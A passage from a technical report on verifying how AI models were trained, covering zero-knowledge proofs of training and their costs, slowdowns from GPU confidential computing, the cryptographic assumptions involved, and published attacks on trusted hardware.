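The trainer then has to use the fixed-point model. If it trains in floating point and repeats the run in fixed point for the proof, the two sets of weights will diverge over many steps, and the proof will describe a different model from the one in use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this gap acceptable for proving a model's answers but not for proving training, where the aim is to show that particular GPU operations took place. Fixed point is also poorly suited to numbers of very different sizes. With a scaling factor of 2¹⁶, any gradient smaller than about 0.000008 becomes zero, while floating point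 would preserve it.

### Proofs of floating-point operations

A proof can instead cover the rounding itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a zkVM, a virtual machine that produces a zero-knowledge proof that it ran a program correctly. Their zkVM would have built-in routines for BF16 and FP32, two floating-point formats widely used in training, so the proof would cover the same operations that the GPU carried out.

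In the example above, both 100 and 101 are correct results, so the proof must use the same order of additions as the GPU. The trainer must therefore fix the order of every addition. On eight H100 GPUs training a model with 7 billion weights, fixing the order slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%, although some ways of splitting a model across GPUs are much harder to make repeatable.

The greater difficulty is that rounding rules out the shortcut for matrix products. Freivalds' check and sumcheck rely on simple algebraic rules that hold for exact products but fail when results are rounded after every addition. To confirm a rounded entry, the zkVM has to redo its additions one by one. Checking every entry this way would mean repeating the entire multiplication in the much slower zkVM, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking only a random sample. They have published a design and cost estimates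 but have not yet built the system.

### Proofs that tolerate bounded error

Bitan and colleagues changed the sumcheck protocol itself. The prover and verifier compute with real or complex numbers, where distance has a meaning, and the verifier accepts each message if it is within a tolerance δ of what it should be. The protocol then limits the chance of accepting a claim whose error is larger than some bound Δ. With v rounds and polynomials of degree d, that chance is at most

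vd/|S| + 2ᵛ · ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c)

where |S| is the number of possible challenges and c is roughly 2d for complex numbers. The first term also appears in the exact protocol. The second is the price of tolerance, and it falls slowly as the checks get stricter.

The approximate protocol needs much more precision because its tolerance for error gives a prover a new way to cheat. In the exact protocol, a false claim stays false from round to round unless a random challenge happens to make it true. In the approximate one, a prover can shrink its error a little in each round until it fits within the tolerance. Bitan and colleagues calculate that, for the inner product of two lists with about a billion entries each, the checks need 111 bits more precision than the error they are meant to rule out to catch a cheating prover half the time. With 227 extra bits, the chance of missing one falls below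 one in a billion.

BF16 keeps only 8 significant bits, so a trainer could not feed its GPU's results straight into the protocol. The trainer would have to recompute the sums at much higher precision and then show that the GPU's results were close to them.

Fiat–Shamir makes the problem worse, because a prover that generates its own challenges can privately try different messages until it gets a favourable challenge. Bitan and colleagues found that a cheating prover's chance of making enough progress in a round is roughly its overall chance of success raised to the power 2/v, where v is the number of rounds. If the overall chance is one in a billion over 30 rounds, the chance in each round is about one in four, so a few retries per round would be enough to cheat. To prevent this, the verifier would have to send live challenges or demand far more precision.

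Bitan and colleagues left open the extension from single sums to whole computations. Das, Gupta and colleagues supplied it in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (November 2026), with a protocol for computations arranged in layers, as neural networks are. The verifier always accepts an honest prover's result if its error is at most a threshold Δ₀, and almost always rejects a result whose error exceeds a larger threshold Δ. Between the two there is no guarantee. The extra precision sufficient to separate the thresholds grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Once the prover has accurate intermediate values, its work grows only slightly faster than the size of the computation.

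Das and colleagues also give a zero-knowledge version, but its messages are at least roughly as long as the secret inputs. For a step of Llama 3.1 405B, those inputs would include 810 gigabytes of weights. The work is theoretical, and nobody has yet used it to prove a training step.

Even an efficient version would leave a trainer some freedom to alter the weights. If each step may be off by up to Δ, a trainer could push the weights in a chosen direction by slightly less than Δ every time, and over a million steps the pushes could add up. A verifier would have to set the tolerance small enough to limit the total, or also test whether the errors look random.

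### What the verifier still has to trust

The verifier has to trust that certain mathematical problems are hard. Pedersen commitments depend on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x given g and gˣ in a suitable group. Someone who could solve it could open a commitment to different numbers, and so get a false proof of training accepted. The data and weights would stay secret, because the random number k hides them even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Other systems build their commitments from hash functions and Merkle trees, and depend on nobody being able to find two inputs with the same hash.

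Some schemes also need a setup ceremony. KZG, a widely used commitment scheme, relies on public values computed from a secret number that everyone involved must then destroy, because anyone who keeps it can forge proofs. In practice, many people each contribute a part of the number. The setup is safe if at least one of them deletes their part, but the verifier has to trust that someone did. Hash-based commitments don't need this ceremony, nor do zkDL's, which follow a scheme called Hyrax.

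The equations must also describe the declared training procedure correctly. Suppose a programmer forgets the equation b(b − 1) = 0 in the ReLU check. For the number 6, the correct bits worth 1, 2, 4 and −8 are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the output is 6. A cheating prover could instead supply 0, −1, 0 and −1, which also add up to 6. The output (1 − s) × 6 would then be 12, and the proof of this wrong answer would still pass verification. Flaws of this kind have been found in deployed proof systems. A verifier therefore needs to have someone audit the equations and the software that checks the proof, much as it would audit the measured program in a trusted execution environment.

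### Whether AI has weakened the assumptions

In 2026, AI models began finding new attacks on cryptography. None of the published attacks breaks the assumptions behind the proofs described here, but the discrete logarithm now looks less secure than hash functions.

On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to remove several common encryption methods, but it did not say that anyone had broken them. Eight technology companies, including Cloudflare, supported the call to upgrade. *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reported that Cloudflare's chief executive, asked which systems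 to worry about, singled out RSA and elliptic curves. Pedersen commitments usually use elliptic curves.

Despite its title, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) noted that no AI company had publicly announced a method for breaking current public-key encryption. Outsiders cannot yet judge the companies' findings. If they include a practical way to compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, proofs like zkDL's will lose their value as evidence. So will attestation quotes, because the chips' signatures also rely on elliptic curves.

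The public results mainly concern lattices, grids of points in hundreds of dimensions that underlie the main replacements for today's public-key encryption. Claude found an attack on structured lattices, which Anthropic published in late November. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, and Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, described the damage to the underlying mathematics as slight. The attack affects proof systems with lattice commitments, which some researchers favour as protection against quantum computers, but it does not affect zkDL or hash-based systems.

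Hash functions have resisted attacks best. Like the cipher AES, they belong to symmetric cryptography. In July, Anthropic reported that a model had found an improved attack on a version of AES-128 reduced from 10 rounds to 7. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) saw no threat to the full cipher and thought it perhaps more significant that the model had found nothing stronger.

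Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, argues that hash functions contain fewer patterns for AI to exploit than lattices do. He co-invented STARKs, a family of hash-based proofs, and runs a company built on them, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. The argument also applies less well to Poseidon, the hash function Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use for many of their commitments because its simple field arithmetic takes little computation to prove. That simplicity also gives attackers more structure to exploit, and cryptographers have studied Poseidon for far less time than older hash functions such as SHA-256.

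## How much does hardware attestation slow training, and at what scale has it run?

Producing an attestation quote takes about a second, but the confidential mode that makes the quote useful slows training because data must be encrypted whenever it leaves a chip. In published measurements on a single eight-GPU server, training took 11% to 48% longer. A frontier run needs thousands of servers working together, and confidential mode currently disables the fast data path between them.

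### Measurements on one server

Asad and Grunseid trained models on eight B200 GPUs with confidential mode on and off. They used the same server, disks and GPUs each time, so the runs differed only in the GPU setting and in Intel's protection of the virtual machine. They also restarted the system between runs, because an early run without these controls had overstated one job's slowdown as 16% instead of 2%.

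For a model with 41 billion weights in BF16, a training step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, had an 11% slowdown at about 43 billion weights. Training the 41-billion-weight model in FP8, an 8-bit number format meant to speed up arithmetic, raised its slowdown to 24%.

Nearly all of the slowdown comes from communication. Data inside a GPU is unencrypted, so matrix multiplication runs at full speed. Training the 41-billion-weight model involved dividing each layer's matrices among the eight GPUs, which had to add up their partial results repeatedly during each step, an operation called an all-reduce. The mixture of experts has to send tokens to the GPUs that hold the right sub-networks. In a separate test on four B200s, confidential mode cut the speed of an all-reduce from 185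 to 156 gigabytes a second and raised the delay for a short message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

The FP8 result is harder to explain. Asad and Grunseid suggest that faster arithmetic shortens the step, so the same communication takes up a larger share of it. Something else must have contributed, because their unprotected FP8 step was slightly longer than the BF16 one, and confidential mode added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step, compared with 1.85 seconds to the BF16 step.

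Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and benefits from reports of a small slowdown. They did not measure training across several servers, or the time it takes to attest the machine and start the confidential virtual machine. A trainer would have to repeat both of those steps after every interruption.

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, reported larger slowdowns. Their employer, Tinfoil, also sells confidential computing. They fine-tuned two models, either by updating all the weights or with LoRA, a less demanding method that trains a small set of added weights. They reported lost throughput, which is a smaller percentage than the extra time, because a job that runs at 79% of its normal speed takes 27% longer. The table gives all the results as extra time.

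| Study | Model and method | GPUs | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 43B mixture of experts | 8 B200 | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41B dense, BF16 | 8 B200 | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41B dense, FP8 | 8 B200 | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200 | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300 | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300 | 42% |
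| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200 | 48% |

LoRA slows down most because it does less arithmetic per step while the fixed overhead stays about the same. Frontier training does a lot of arithmetic per step, which suggests its slowdown would be closer to the lower figures. But Verma and Drean ran each configuration only once per mode, and the two studies used different models and software, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between their results comes from the type of training.

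They also disagree about the cause. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs. Verma and Drean found that each small exchange between GPUs took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell, but also 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper, which does not encrypt NVLink. They conclude that most of this delay comes from set-up work in NVIDIA's closed firmware. Encryption also prevents Blackwell's NVLink switches from adding up numbers on their way between GPUs, so the GPUs have to do the adding and exchange more data. NVIDIA might be able to speed up the firmware, but to get the switches adding again, it would have to give them access to the unencrypted data, and the verifier would then have to trust the switches too.

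*Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that NVIDIA measured throughput losses of 1% to 7.5% on its B300 system. NVIDIA tested only inference, the use of a finished model, so the results give little indication of how much training would slow.

### What a 12% slowdown costs

Suppose a training run takes 90 days and costs $100 million without confidential mode, and its cost rises in proportion to its length. A 12% slowdown, midway between the two lowest figures in the table, would add 10.8 days and $12 million. A trainer with a deadline could instead use about 12% more GPUs, at a similar added cost. A 27% slowdown would add about 24 days and $27 million.

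These sums assume that a slowdown measured on one server stays the same across thousands, and nobody has shown that it does.

### Why an earlier study found slowdowns of 40 times

Lee, Wang and colleagues at the University of Southern California measured much larger slowdowns in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). On four GPUs, encryption made a training step take 8.68 times as long on average. For GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion weights, a step took 41.6 times as long on four GPUs and 81.8 times as long on eight.

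NVIDIA had not yet released drivers that encrypted traffic between GPUs, so Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption in software that ran on the GPUs. They checked the emulation against a real H100 in confidential mode. Training times under the two differed by 1.3% on average for language models and by up to 16% for image models. The check used only one GPU, so it could not measure how quickly NVIDIA's hardware would encrypt traffic between GPUs.

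They studied data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. The GPUs then have to combine their gradients, which they do with an all-reduce. In the usual method, n GPUs form a ring and each divides its gradients into n chunks:

1. For n − 1 rounds, every GPU sends a chunk to the next GPU in the ring, which adds its own values. Each GPU ends up with one chunk of the complete sum.
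2. For another n − 1 rounds, the GPUs pass the finished chunks around the ring until every GPU has all of them.

In each round, a GPU encrypts the chunk it sends and decrypts the one it receives. An all-reduce therefore takes two operations in each of 2(n − 1) rounds, or 4(n − 1) in total. If a training step includes k all-reduces, each GPU performs this many cryptographic operations per step:

4k(n − 1)

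GPT-2-XL needed 142 all-reduces per step, which gives a count of 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 on four GPUs. ResNet-50, a small image model, needed five, which gives 4 × 5 × 3 = 60.

The training software starts an all-reduce whenever it has collected a certain amount of gradient data, so that communication can overlap with computation. Lee and colleagues raised this amount from 44 to 430 megabytes, which cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. The encryption overhead per transfer rose to 1.6 times its previous level, but the total fell by 90%. Training GPT-2-XL still took 3.03 times as long as it did without protection.

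The number of operations grows steadily with the number of GPUs, but the amount of data each GPU sends levels off because the chunks get smaller. For gradients of G bytes and n GPUs, each GPU sends 2G(n − 1)/n bytes, which is G with two GPUs, 1.5G with four, and never more than 2G. When Lee and colleagues went from two GPUs to four, the overhead tripled, as did the number of operations. The emulation's overhead therefore came mainly from a fixed delay for each operation.

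That overhead was very high. Unprotected training steps on two GPUs took between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, depending on the model. Even at 0.2 seconds, a 41.6-fold slowdown spread over 1,704 operations adds nearly 5 milliseconds to each. On real Blackwell hardware, Verma and Drean measured a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange, plus a loss of about a tenth of the bandwidth on large transfers.

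Part of the difference comes from the encryption method, AES-GCM. It produces a tag that reveals tampering, and each step in calculating the tag depends on the previous one. GPUs are slow at this because they are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to the link's full speed, according to an answer in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum.

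The GPT-2-XL test was also an extreme case because each GPU had room for only one example at a time, which left little useful computation relative to the encryption. When Lee and colleagues divided the weights between two GPUs, as trainers of large models usually do, training slowed by only 21%. Their formula still explains why many small exchanges slow training, but the 41.6-fold figure does not apply to current hardware.

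### The blocked path between servers

GPUs in different servers normally communicate through GPUDirect RDMA. A network card reads data directly from one GPU's memory and sends it to the other server, where a second card writes it into a GPU's memory. The CPUs do not handle the data.

NVIDIA (2025) listed GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential mode in its August release notes and as unsupported in its *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025). Asad and Grunseid confirmed in June 2026 that it was still blocked. The network card is outside the protected area, so a confidential GPU can't give it direct access to its memory. Data must instead travel from the GPU to the CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the other GPU, passing through an encrypted bounce buffer at each end.

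This detour is slow. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second between a CPU and a confidential GPU. Only one CPU core at a time handles the encryption for each GPU, and using more program threads did not make transfers faster. By comparison, each GPU in the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B had a 400-gigabit network connection, which carries 50 gigabytes a second in each direction.

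A rough calculation for that model shows why this matters more than a slowdown of 10 to 13%. Meta divided each copy of the model among 128 GPUs and trained 128 copies in parallel. Each GPU held about 3.2 billion weights, with gradients of 6.3 gigabytes in BF16. Combining gradients across the copies in a ring would require each GPU to send about 12.6 gigabytes per step and receive the same amount. Over a direct connection at 50 gigabytes a second each way, this exchange would take a quarter of a second. If all 25 gigabytes had to pass through the encrypted path at 10 gigabytes a second, it would take 2.5 seconds, compared with about six seconds for a whole training step.

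If the GPUs had to wait for the entire transfer, the run would take about 40% longer. For the 90-day run above, that would add 36 days and $40 million, on top of the overhead inside each server. A trainer could hide some of the delay by computing during the transfer, but both studies of real hardware found that confidential mode causes many copies between CPU and GPU to block other work. The calculation also leaves out the CPU's work to encrypt the data again for the network.

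None of these studies measured training across multiple servers, so the true slowdown could be well above or below this estimate. Verda, a European cloud company that rents out confidential B200 and B300 servers, calls training across several of them a hard problem that the industry is still solving.

### Planned remedies

The main remedy is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), an industry standard meant to make bounce buffers unnecessary. Once the virtual machine has verified a device, the device can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, while a companion standard, IDE, encrypts the PCIe link. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must also be able to pass the encrypted traffic, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Intel's version for its CPUs is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

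Restoring GPUDirect RDMA would require the network card to support TDISP too, so that it and the GPU could exchange data inside the same protected area. Asad and Grunseid expect this to remove the detour, but in June 2026 the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet available for their system. The network cards would also become part of the trusted computing base, so the verifier would have to check their attestations too.

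NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 reduces the problem by protecting 72 GPUs as one group. One of Meta's 128-GPU model copies would fit in two racks instead of 16 servers, so more of the traffic could stay on encrypted NVLink. The racks still communicate with each other over InfiniBand or Ethernet, and a large site has hundreds of them. For example, the site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs that NVIDIA is working on with the Japanese company Noetra would fill about 382 racks.

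No one appears to have independently measured training in Rubin's confidential mode yet. CoreWeave, a cloud company, got the first Vera Rubin rack running in June 2026, but the results it then published were for inference.

### The largest runs so far

The largest model known to have been trained in confidential mode is probably Kimi K2-Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Verma and Drean mention that Tinfoil worked with a company called Workshop Labs to measure the overhead of post-training it (further training of an existing model). Kimi K2 models have a trillion weights and use 32 billion of them for each token (Kimi Team, 2025). But the work used Hopper GPUs, which NVIDIA can protect only in groups of up to eight, and its purpose was to measure speed. It also provides no evidence about the original training, which Moonshot had already done on 15.5 trillion tokens.

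Atlas kept signed records of training but did not attest the GPUs. No published run appears to have combined attested GPUs with a signed record from the first checkpoint to the last.

Eight GPUs are very few for training a frontier model. In Asad and Grunseid's BF16 test, each B200 performed 550 trillion operations a second in confidential mode. At that speed, an eight-GPU server would need about 72 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about 270 years to train Llama 3.1 405B.

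## How much do proofs of training cost, and how large a model have they covered?

The largest neural networks with proofs of complete training steps have 10 to 12 million weights. Proving one step on a small batch of data takes between one second and about 15 minutes, depending on the system. Llama 3.1 405B has more than 30,000 times as many weights and needed nearly a million steps, each on millions of tokens. Some published proofs involve models with billions of weights, but they cover much less than training.

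### Complete training steps

Garg and colleagues published the first practical system in 2023. It covered a simple statistical model, logistic regression, with about 1,000 weights. When *zkLLMPoT* re-ran it, the commitments took about an hour and the proof another ten minutes.

zkDL, from the same year, moved to a neural network with 10 million weights. Sun and colleagues trained it to classify small images in batches of 64 and produced the proofs on one NVIDIA A100, the generation before the H100. When they proved each layer in turn, a step took 49 seconds. Stacking the layers of a step into one proof cut this to 6.2 seconds, and stacking 16 steps cut it to 0.84 seconds per step. Larger stacks saved no more proving time because they no longer fitted in the GPU's memory, but they did reduce the verifier's work. With 1,024 steps in a stack, the proofs and commitments averaged 8.7 kilobytes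 per step and took 0.19 seconds per step to verify.

Over a million steps, that would still add up to 8.7 gigabytes for the verifier to check, which would take more than two days. Kaizen avoids this because its verifier needs only the latest proof, but its prover is much slower. The preprint of *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* gave 22 minutes per iteration for VGG-11, an image model with 10 million weights, on batches of 16. *zkLLMPoT* quotes later figures of 15 minutes for the proof and 4 minutes for the commitments. VGG-11 applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so it does more arithmetic per weight than zkDL's network.

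SUMMER, by Li and Fan, appears to cover the largest model of any complete training proof from 2025 and 2026, a recurrent network with 12 million weights. It proves the forward pass, backward pass and weight update. Proving one iteration takes 70.1 seconds, 8.5 times faster than with the recursive method they used for comparison, and the final proof stays small no matter how long the run is. At that rate, proving a million iterations would take more than two years.

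| System | Model | Weights | Unit proved | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | 1,000 | Whole run | 10 min, plus 62 min for commitments | 350 MB | 30 s |
| zkDL | Fully connected network | 10 million | One step, averaged over 1,024 | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB with commitments | 0.19 s |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10 million | One iteration and the previous proof | 15 min, plus 4 min for commitments | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
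| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | One iteration | 5.5 min | 9 kB | 0.006 s |
| SUMMER | Recurrent network | 12 million | One iteration, folded into a proof of the run | 70 s | 165 kB | 0.02 s |

The times cannot be used to rank the systems because the systems handled different networks and batch sizes. The column of weights shows that the largest network with a complete proof hardly grew between 2023 and 2026.

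### LoRA and inference

*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of single LoRA fine-tuning steps for models with up to 13 billion weights, the slowest taking 249 seconds. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only the matrices it adds. If those matrices have rank 8, a common choice, Llama 2 13B would have about 3.3 million trained weights, or 0.025% of the total. The proof does not cover how the original 13 billion weights were produced.

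Freezing these weights also saves the prover a lot of work, because it can commit to them once and reuse the commitment. For the slowest model, this commitment took 554 seconds, more than twice as long as proving the step. In full training, nearly every weight changes at every step, so the prover would have to commit to billions of new numbers each time.

The verifier's work is already manageable. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that the proof of a whole LoRA run is 4.1 megabytes and that a laptop can verify it in 0.18 seconds. The prover needed at least 16.8 seconds per step, or nearly two days for 10,000 steps.

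Proofs of inference are easier still. zkLLM, the best-known system, takes 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a 13-billion-weight model processed a 2,048-token text correctly. This covers one forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, so a first guess is that proving the training arithmetic on the same text would take three times as long, or 40 minutes. A batch of 16 million tokens contains about 7,800 texts of that length.

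That guess also leaves out the new methods the prover would need for the gradients of functions such as softmax, and the proof of the optimiser's update. An inference proof can treat each request separately, but training is stateful and often randomised, as Allen and colleagues point out, so a training proof also has to link every step to the one before and show that the trainer did not choose the "random" numbers to suit itself.

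Published inference times are also not always easy to reproduce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports re-running zkLLM on a 7-billion-weight model, timing one layer and multiplying the result by 32. The total was 25.5 minutes, nearly twice the published time for the 13-billion-weight model. The re-run used a slower version of the A100 and a reworked release of the code. That release also lacked a check tying the proof to the weights' values, so verification still succeeded after someone changed the weights.

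### Proving a result instead of the training

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, has "proof of training" in its title and covers language models with up to 13 billion weights. What it proves is how well a finished model predicts a text:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss, and the range of acceptable values.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the text.
4. The trainer proves the model's loss on that text without revealing the weights.

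The order matters because a trainer who knew the text in advance could train the model on it.

For 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the trainer has to do this only once per model. Verification takes less than half a second. These timings are sums of separate benchmarks for the main operations in the model, not measurements of complete proofs. The benchmarks used made-up numbers in matrices of the right size, and some values are interpolated.

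*zkLLMPoT* compares these times favourably with Kaizen's 15 minutes per iteration for a much smaller model, although Kaizen proves an update to the weights, while *zkLLMPoT* only evaluates existing weights.

Suppose a company says it adapted a model to medicine by training it on licensed biomedical papers. In earlier experiments that *zkLLMPoT* cites, such training lowered the loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A proof of a 0.99 loss would show that the company's model predicts biomedical text well, but the company could produce an equally valid proof if it had trained on pirated papers, used ten times the declared compute or copied a competitor's weights. The proof therefore supports none of the four claims about code, data, compute and undeclared updates. It would help a regulator who wants to test a secret model confirm that the developer ran the test on the committed weights.

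### The estimate of 500,000 times

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues take what they call the prevailing estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). By their account, the paper estimates that a zero-knowledge proof would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. A $100 million run would then cost about $50 trillion. If the prover used the same GPUs as the trainer, proving 67 days of training would take about 92,000 years.

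The figure is an estimate for the proof methods that existed in mid-2025, because nobody has proved a run anywhere near this size. Baker and colleagues studied how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Their six proposed layers of verification are based on chip security features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, and do not include proofs of training.

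Measured ratios are lower, although they come from easier tasks. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that proving one layer of inference with zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. For LoRA, the ratio depends heavily on how long an ordinary step takes. Liao and colleagues describe their proofs as about three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary fine-tuning, but their times for a 3-billion-weight model, 122 seconds for the proof and 0.89 seconds for ordinary fine-tuning, give a ratio of 137.

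*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives much higher ratios for a 7-billion-weight model, from 5,000 for a 64-token text to 11,100 for a 2,048-token text. The second ratio is hard to believe, because the proof took 253 seconds and the ordinary step would therefore have taken 23 milliseconds. An A100 at its full rated speed needs about 90 milliseconds for the forward pass alone. With a realistic step time, the ratio would be closer to 1,000.

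### What a proof of Llama 3.1 405B would take

zkDL offers the best basis for an extrapolation, because it proves complete training steps and Sun and colleagues published the size of the network and the batch. By the usual rule of six operations per weight and example, a step in their test involved 6 × 10⁷ × 64 = 3.8 × 10⁹ operations. Proving it took 0.86 seconds, so one A100 proved about 4.5 × 10⁹ operations a second.

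To apply this rate to Llama 3.1 405B, one has to assume that:

- proving time grows in proportion to the number of operations
- a language model's operations take no longer to prove than those of zkDL's simpler network
- the model could be trained in zkDL's fixed-point arithmetic
- the prover could divide the work perfectly among 16,384 GPUs, with no time lost in combining the proofs.

Proving 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would then take 8.5 × 10¹⁵ GPU-seconds, or about 16,000 years on the whole cluster. That is about 90,000 times as long as the training took.

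The first assumption is probably much too pessimistic. When Sun and colleagues raised the batch size from 16 to 64, the arithmetic quadrupled but the proving time stayed almost the same. This is because the work in sumcheck grows with the number of entries in the matrices, not with the arithmetic needed to multiply them. In zkDL's test, the weights had 10 million entries and each batch produced only about half a million hidden-layer outputs, so the weights determined the proving time. In a frontier run, each batch has so many tokens that the intermediate values far outnumber the weights.

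A second extrapolation therefore counts the numbers the prover must process. zkDL's prover processed about 20 million weights and gradients in 0.86 seconds, or 23 million a second. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each producing roughly 240,000 intermediate values per token, so each token involves 30 million values and as many gradients. Proving those would take 2.6 seconds. The cluster would need about 75 years to prove training on 15 trillion tokens.

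This estimate is more likely too low than too high because it leaves out the attention scores, which compare each token with earlier ones, and the lookups for softmax. In *zkLLMPoT*'s benchmarks, softmax alone accounted for more than half of the proving time. As a cross-check, scaling up the 253-second LoRA proof for 2,048 tokens in proportion to the weights and tokens gives about 200 years, although LoRA skips the gradients of the frozen weights.

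| Basis | Multiple of training time | Time on 16,384 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues' estimate | 500,000 | 92,000 years |
| zkDL, scaled by operations | 90,000 | 16,000 years |
| 7-billion-weight LoRA step, scaled by weights and tokens | 1,100 | 200 years |
| zkDL, scaled by numbers handled | 400 | 75 years |

The two lower rows suit large models better because they reflect how sumcheck works, but both leave out part of full training. An overhead in the thousands therefore seems more likely than one of 500,000. All the rows except the first are based on A100 measurements, and newer GPUs would shorten the times somewhat.

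### Parallel proving

Once the prover has committed to the weights before and after every training step, different GPUs can prove different steps at the same time and combine the results later. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total work. Tan and colleagues note that for proofs that follow training from start to finish, the work grows in proportion to the number of iterations. If proving takes 1,000 times as much computation as training, finishing the proof in the same 67 days as the training would take about 16 million GPUs. For comparison, Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

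To prove steps later, the prover must also either store their intermediate values or recompute them. For Llama 3.1 405B, the values from a single step would fill about a petabyte at two bytes each, so a prover would have to recompute most of them from checkpoints. Memory is also a constraint for much smaller models. In tests for *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving a LoRA step for a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens used up to 56 gigabytes of GPU memory, too much for a 40-gigabyte A100, even though the prover handled one layer at a time.

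### Faster provers

Better provers would reduce the total work, and proofs of inference have become much faster. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. That is about 20 times zkLLM's rate, for a model more than twice as large, though on a newer GPU. Attestable's prover works directly with 8-bit whole numbers, which AI chips multiply quickly. Proofs of training might speed up in the same way if developers could train large models accurately in a whole-number format that suits proofs, but nobody has shown that they can.

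Specialised chips may speed up proofs by less than the reported figures, because designers often report the speed-up for a single operation, and the other operations then take up most of the time. If sumcheck takes 40% of the proving time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole proof becomes only about 1.5 times as fast. A system called Chimera achieved a similar result, with sumcheck eight times as fast and complete proofs 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast. Of 20 accelerator designs reviewed in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, only three had been tested on neural networks, all of them image models.

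Software improvements can be just as disappointing. For the same paper, Xia, Xu and Wang made four changes to zkLLM that should have saved time, such as keeping intermediate values on the GPU instead of writing them to disk. Some slowed other parts of the proof, and the total time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

If proving a training run costs 1,000 times as much as the run itself, a prover that was 100 times faster would still add $1 billion to a $100 million run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think developers would accept an overhead of a few per cent at most. Reducing it to 5% would take a 20,000-fold improvement, so they propose proving only a random sample of steps.

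## How have researchers broken trusted hardware?

A quote is good evidence only if the chip keeps its keys secret, protects the virtual machine's memory and measures the software correctly. Researchers have broken all three guarantees, in one case with $159 of parts. Most of these attacks aim to steal a cloud customer's data. A trainer who wants to deceive a verifier already has the data and the weights, so the attacks that matter most for training attestation are those that steal a signing key or falsify a measurement.

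### Secrets left in the processor

Programs on a server share the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. To save time, a processor often starts working with data before checking whether the running program is allowed to read it. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces in the caches that another program can detect by timing its own memory accesses.

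Foreshadow (2018) used such traces to attack Intel's SGX, an older trusted execution environment that protects a single program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. An attacker who could run software on the machine could extract its attestation key. Intel responded by updating the microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor, and replacing the attestation keys.

In November 2026, a team from ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall, an attack that exploits another leak of this kind in AMD's server chips. The attacker controls the hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker uses the hypervisor to make a confidential virtual machine fail to start, which leaves part of the machine's saved state in the cache. *SKYFALL* traces the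 leak to a shortcut in how AMD's processors look up cached data. The processors first compare short hashes of addresses, and a secret's address can have the same hash as one the attacker is allowed to use.

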